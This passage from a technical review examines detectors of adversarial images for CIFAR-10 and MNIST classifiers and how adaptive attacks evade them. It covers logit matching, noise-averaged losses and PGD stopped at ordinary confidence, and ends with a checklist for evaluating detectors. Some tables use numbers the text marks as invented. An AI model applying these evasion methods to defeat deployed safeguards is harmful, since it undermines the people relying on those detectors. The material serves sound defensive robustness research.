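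Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, measured the confidence of 14 CIFAR-10 classifiers on PGD images. They report AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one (0.5 is guessing). A detector that flags low confidence scored 0.370 at a max-norm limit of 2/255, 0.105 at 4/255 and 0.023 at 8/255, where the classifiers were nearly always more confident on the attacked image than on the clean one.

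Flagging high confidence instead would turn 0.023 into 0.977, and the detector would look excellent until an attacker stopped a few steps earlier. *Learning to Verify* (2026) still lists confidence as a useful baseline because it takes little compute, but notes that it can miss high-confidence mistakes.

### The Odds are Odd

*The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) proposes a detector that adds random noise to an image and checks whether its logits stay stable. The paper argues that an attack's changes are finely tuned to one image, so noise partly undoes them and moves the logits back towards the true class.

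For the predicted class $y$ and every other class $i$, the detector computes

$$s_i = \left(z_y(x) - z_i(x)\right) - \mathbb{E}_\delta\left[z_y(x+\delta) - z_i(x+\delta)\right]$$

where δ is the noise and the second term is an average over many noisy copies. It rejects the image if $s_i$ exceeds a threshold for any class. (The full version also standardises the score for each pair of classes.)

On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 99.1% of PGD images and wrongly rejected 0.2% of clean ones. Varying the number of PGD steps from 10 to 1,000 made almost no difference. Roth and colleagues also tried an attack designed to account for the noise, which averaged its loss over 100 noisy copies at each step. The detector still caught 71.4% of these attacks and wrongly rejected 4.5% of clean images.

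Tramèr and colleagues found the weakness by looking at the two terms separately. The first is the logit gap on the image itself, which measures confidence. The second is the gap that remains under noise. These invented numbers show how different attacks affect them, for a detector with a threshold of 4:

| Image that the model calls a dog | Gap | Average gap under noise | Score | Rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
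| Genuine dog | 10 | 9 | 1 | No |
| Cat, smallest possible change | 0.1 | −6 | 6.1 | Yes |
| Cat, finished PGD | 40 | 25 | 15 | Yes |
| Cat, finished PGD averaged over noise | 40 | 34 | 6 | Yes |
| Cat, logits matched to a genuine dog | 10 | 7 | 3 | No |
| Cat, logits matched and averaged over noise | 10 | 9 | 1 | No |

Averaging over noise makes the attack more stable, but cross-entropy still pushes the gap far above normal. A large gap can fall further, so the score stays high. The attacker needs a loss that stops rewarding higher confidence once confidence reaches a normal level.

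Tramèr and colleagues therefore picked a clean image $x_t$ from another class and used PGD to minimise

$$\lVert z(x') - z(x_t) \rVert_2^2$$

As with the squared distance that they used against Max-Mahalanobis training, saturation cannot stall the attack.

Logit matching fooled the classifier every time at a max-norm limit of 8/255. The detector caught 17% of the images with one source of noise and 10% with ten under the same overall false-positive limit. When Tramèr and colleagues then averaged the matching loss over noisy copies, detection fell to 0%. Roth and colleagues had also averaged over noise, so the drop came from changing the loss.

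Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, independently found nearly the same attack. They matched the average logits of a class, with and without noise, rather than those of a single image. The detection rate fell to 2.2% or less at a false positive rate of 5%.

They also tried to repair the detector by training a small neural network to recognise the mimicking images. It caught 62.7% of them, but only 1.7% once the attack also targeted that network. Repeating the cycle of attack and retraining raised the final detection rate only to 2.9%. A detector trained to catch one adaptive attack therefore needs testing against a new one.

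### Detectors that measure the gradient

Most detectors can use only the predicted label, and the loss gradient for that label shrinks as confidence grows, whether or not the prediction is right.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a two-class model has a typical clean gap of 12 and that only 1% of clean images have gaps above 20. Suppose also that the gradient of the logit difference always has length 1. A detector flags any image whose gradient for the predicted label is shorter than $2 \times 10^{-9}$, the length at a gap of 20:

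| Image | Gap | Gradient length | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical clean image | 12 | $6 \times 10^{-6}$ | No |
| Finished PGD | 30 | $9 \times 10^{-14}$ | Yes |
| PGD stopped at ordinary confidence | 12 | $6 \times 10^{-6}$ | No |
| Smallest possible change | 0.1 | 0.475 | No |

The detector catches the finished attack but misses the same attack stopped earlier. A second threshold for unusually large gradients would catch the last image, but the attack that stopped at a gap of 12 would still pass both thresholds. On the linear model with 3,072 inputs, a signed step of 2/255 changes the gap by 4.8, so an attacker aiming for 12 would land well inside the normal range without needing much precision.

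Most published gradient detectors flag large gradients rather than small ones. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* describes an output-gradient detector that needs no label. It rejects CIFAR-10 images with a gradient size above 2.45, since clean images should have small gradients. In the paper's tests, a Carlini–Wagner attack with an added penalty for being detected escaped detection 78% of the time.

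Lust and Condurache also expect clean images to score low. Their detector, GraN, uses the predicted label and a blurred copy of the image. It sums the absolute values of the weight gradients in each layer and passes the totals to a logistic regression, which learns how to weight them. Lust and Condurache report no adaptive attack.

GraN's results are hard to explain if it only flags large gradients. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.847 for an iterative signed attack that stops at the first misclassification and 0.997 for the version that runs to the end, although the longer attack should leave smaller gradients. Blurring may have undone the longer attack more often. It is also possible that GraN learned to flag large gradients for one attack and small ones for the other, because Lust and Condurache trained a separate logistic regression for each. Testing a single detector on both attacks would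 help settle this.

Dhaliwal and Shintre noticed that gradient length alone missed many finished attacks, so their detector also compares the gradient's direction with the gradients of training examples. Clean images should have short weight gradients that point in a similar direction to at least one training gradient. They apparently compute the loss using the predicted label.

Against attacks designed to evade both measurements, the detector's AUROC stayed between 0.87 and 0.96 on MNIST but fell to between 0.50 and 0.59 on a two-class subset of CIFAR-10, little better than guessing.

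### Detectors that attack the image again

Hu's detector rejects images that take too many steps to attack. In *Attack as Defense*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021) proposed the opposite rule, rejecting images that take too few. They reason that training moves clean images away from the decision boundary, while attackers usually stop just beyond it.

Their main version counts signed steps away from the predicted label, so confidence doesn't distort the count the way it did in Hu's detector. On CIFAR-10, it averaged 14 queries to the model for an adversarial image and 65 for a clean one. With a threshold of 35, it caught 93.0% of the adversarial images, with a false positive rate of up to 26%.

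The two rules conflict because their developers had different attacks in mind, so neither a high count nor a low one is a general sign of an attack. Roth and colleagues found that PGD images on CIFAR-10 were slightly farther from the nearest decision boundary than clean ones, with average distances of 0.37 and 0.27. Zhao and colleagues estimated that minimum-change images were much closer to the boundary than clean ones, with distances of 0.0005 and 0.385.

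*Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack* (2020) also depends on attacks stopping early. Its detector runs a Carlini–Wagner attack on the incoming image and measures how far the image has to move. If someone has already attacked the image in the same way, the second attack should move it much less than the first did. This argument is weaker when the first attacker doesn't try to minimise the change.

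Zhao and colleagues tested an attack that requires a minimum logit gap, κ, in favour of the wrong class. On CIFAR-10, raising κ from 0 to 6 increased the number of steps the second attack needed from 1.4 to 24.5. It also doubled the Euclidean size of the change from 0.41 to 0.82, still only about half the 1.6 they allow on this data elsewhere.

On MNIST, the detector caught every image up to κ = 15 and missed only about 3% at κ = 20. The reported CIFAR-10 results for this adaptive test cover only an adversarially trained classifier, so they don't show whether the detector would protect an ordinary one.

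They also considered putting the step count into the attacker's loss, but dismissed this as infeasible because the count is not differentiable and each evaluation requires another attack. The line search that broke Hu's detector would be an obvious attack to try here, since it needed no derivative of the count and usually took no more than 14 checks.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

*A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that flags unusually small gradients. It protects membership inference, which means inferring whether an image was in a model's training data. Models tend to be more confident about images they were trained on, so someone can disguise a new image as a training image by raising the model's confidence in the true label.

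An auditor in this setting receives the true label with the image, so the detector can use the label. Gao and colleagues found that the gradient shrinks as the disguise proceeds, and that real training images generally have larger gradients than disguised ones.

The difference remained among images with similar confidence. Since confidence fixes the gradient factor, the remaining difference should come from the logits' gradients or the mix of wrong classes, unless the confidence groups were too broad. This matched comparison is better evidence than a plain comparison of gradient lengths. However, the attack described is designed only to maximise confidence. A harder test would use an attack that targets ordinary confidence and adds a penalty for an unusually short gradient.

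*GradID* (2025) measures how many dimensions the weight gradients effectively occupy. It reports fewer dimensions for adversarial images than for clean ones, and a detection rate above 92% on CIFAR-10. Normalising a gradient's length might not remove this difference, so the method may detect something other than confidence. But the paper lists its focus on non-adaptive attacks as a limitation, and the earlier detectors also did well against those attacks.

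Kalita and Singh's detector applies six mild changes to an image, such as blurring and a small rotation, and checks whether the prediction and its confidence stay the same, as they should for a clean image. It doesn't use a loss. Against ordinary PGD, its AUROC was 0.83, 0.80 and 0.73 at the three perturbation limits.

They then added a penalty for instability to the attack. With a strong penalty at 8/255, the AUROC fell to 0.05, but only 9% of the attacks still changed the prediction, which suggests a conflict between fooling the classifier and evading the detector. But with a weaker penalty, 86% of the attacks changed the prediction and the AUROC still fell to 0.67. Kalita and Singh tested only this loss and don't claim adversarial robustness. Logit matching would be a natural attack to try next.

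*A Few Large Shifts* (2025), whose detector looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers, measures such a conflict more directly. On successful PGD images, the gradient for fooling the classifier and the gradient for lowering one of the detector's two scores pointed in largely opposite directions, with a median cosine of −0.762. For the other score, the median was 0.088.

On clean images, where an attack begins, the median cosine for the first score was only −0.031, so the conflict appears after PGD has pushed the image past the boundary. This could mean that no image satisfies both goals, or that PGD went past images that do. Measuring the cosine along the path of a logit-matching attack would help distinguish these explanations.

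### How much evasion costs

Developers often reply that an attacker can imitate clean images only by making larger changes to the input. The measurements support this for some attacks more than others. The first row below gives medians for the output-gradient detector, and the others give averages for Dhaliwal and Shintre's detector on the CIFAR-10 subset:

| Original attack | Size of change | Size when evading the detector |
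|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, output-gradient detector | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 2.01 | 4.47 |
| Iterative, stopped at the first mistake | 1.32 | 5.16 |
| Iterative, full length | 4.42 | 4.61 |
| Single step | 5.43 | 5.61 |

Evading detection more than doubled the size of the change for attacks that had tried to keep it small, but added only 3% or 4% for attacks that had already made large changes. If the threat model sets a fixed limit, the attacker can make any change within it, so the smallest successful change is the wrong baseline for judging a detector.

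For Ullah and Khojasteh's CIFAR-10 classifier, a detector that rejected every image with a gap below 3.9 would also reject a tenth of the clean images. To evade it, the attacker would have to push each image past the boundary to a gap of 3.9, instead of just across. On the linear model, a rough estimate of the extra change needed is about 1.6/255 per pixel value, a fifth of the usual limit of 8/255. The detector would therefore stop only attacks that reach the boundary with less than a fifth of the limit left.

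The reply is stronger for adversarially trained classifiers, because the permitted changes move their logits less. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that matching another image's logits is hard on these models. They expect their attack on Roth's detector to be ineffective on such models, and leave open whether a better attack exists.

Zhao and colleagues' results also suggest this. Without the detector, their attack fooled an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier on 72% of images at κ = 0, 21% at κ = 10, and none at κ = 15 or above. With the detector, it succeeded at most 3% of the time. The detector caught the images near the boundary, and the perturbation limit ruled out most of the rest.

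This is the strongest evidence for such detectors, but it comes from only one kind of adaptive attack. Adversarially trained classifiers usually have small logit gaps even on clean images, so a κ far below 10 may be enough for an attacker's images to look normal. A better test would be a fine search over small values of κ, followed by a line search using the detector's decision.

### A checklist for judging a detector

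1. Find out which label the loss uses. If it is the true label, ask how the detector would get it in use.

2. Look at the full range of clean scores, and ask for the detection rate together with the false positive rate. A good average can hide a threshold that rejects a quarter of clean images.

3. Test one fixed detector against a minimum-change attack, a finished PGD run, and PGD stopped at the median clean gap. Retraining it for each attack can hide a rule that changes direction.

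4. Compare clean and adversarial images with the same logit gap. If the difference between their scores disappears, the detector was only measuring confidence.

5. Check for exact zeros, absorption, raw steps and caps on step counts. Any of these can make the score depend on the implementation instead of the image.

6. Match the logits of a clean image from another class. If the detector uses random noise, average the matching loss over that noise. If its score has no useful gradient, search using only its accept-or-reject decisions.

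7. Count the images that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts. In Kalita and Singh's strongest evasion test, over 90% of the attacked images hadn't changed the prediction, so the AUROC mostly described failed attacks.

8. Keep the perturbation limit fixed and run the same test without the detector. For an adversarially trained classifier, the comparison should show how much the detector adds to the training.
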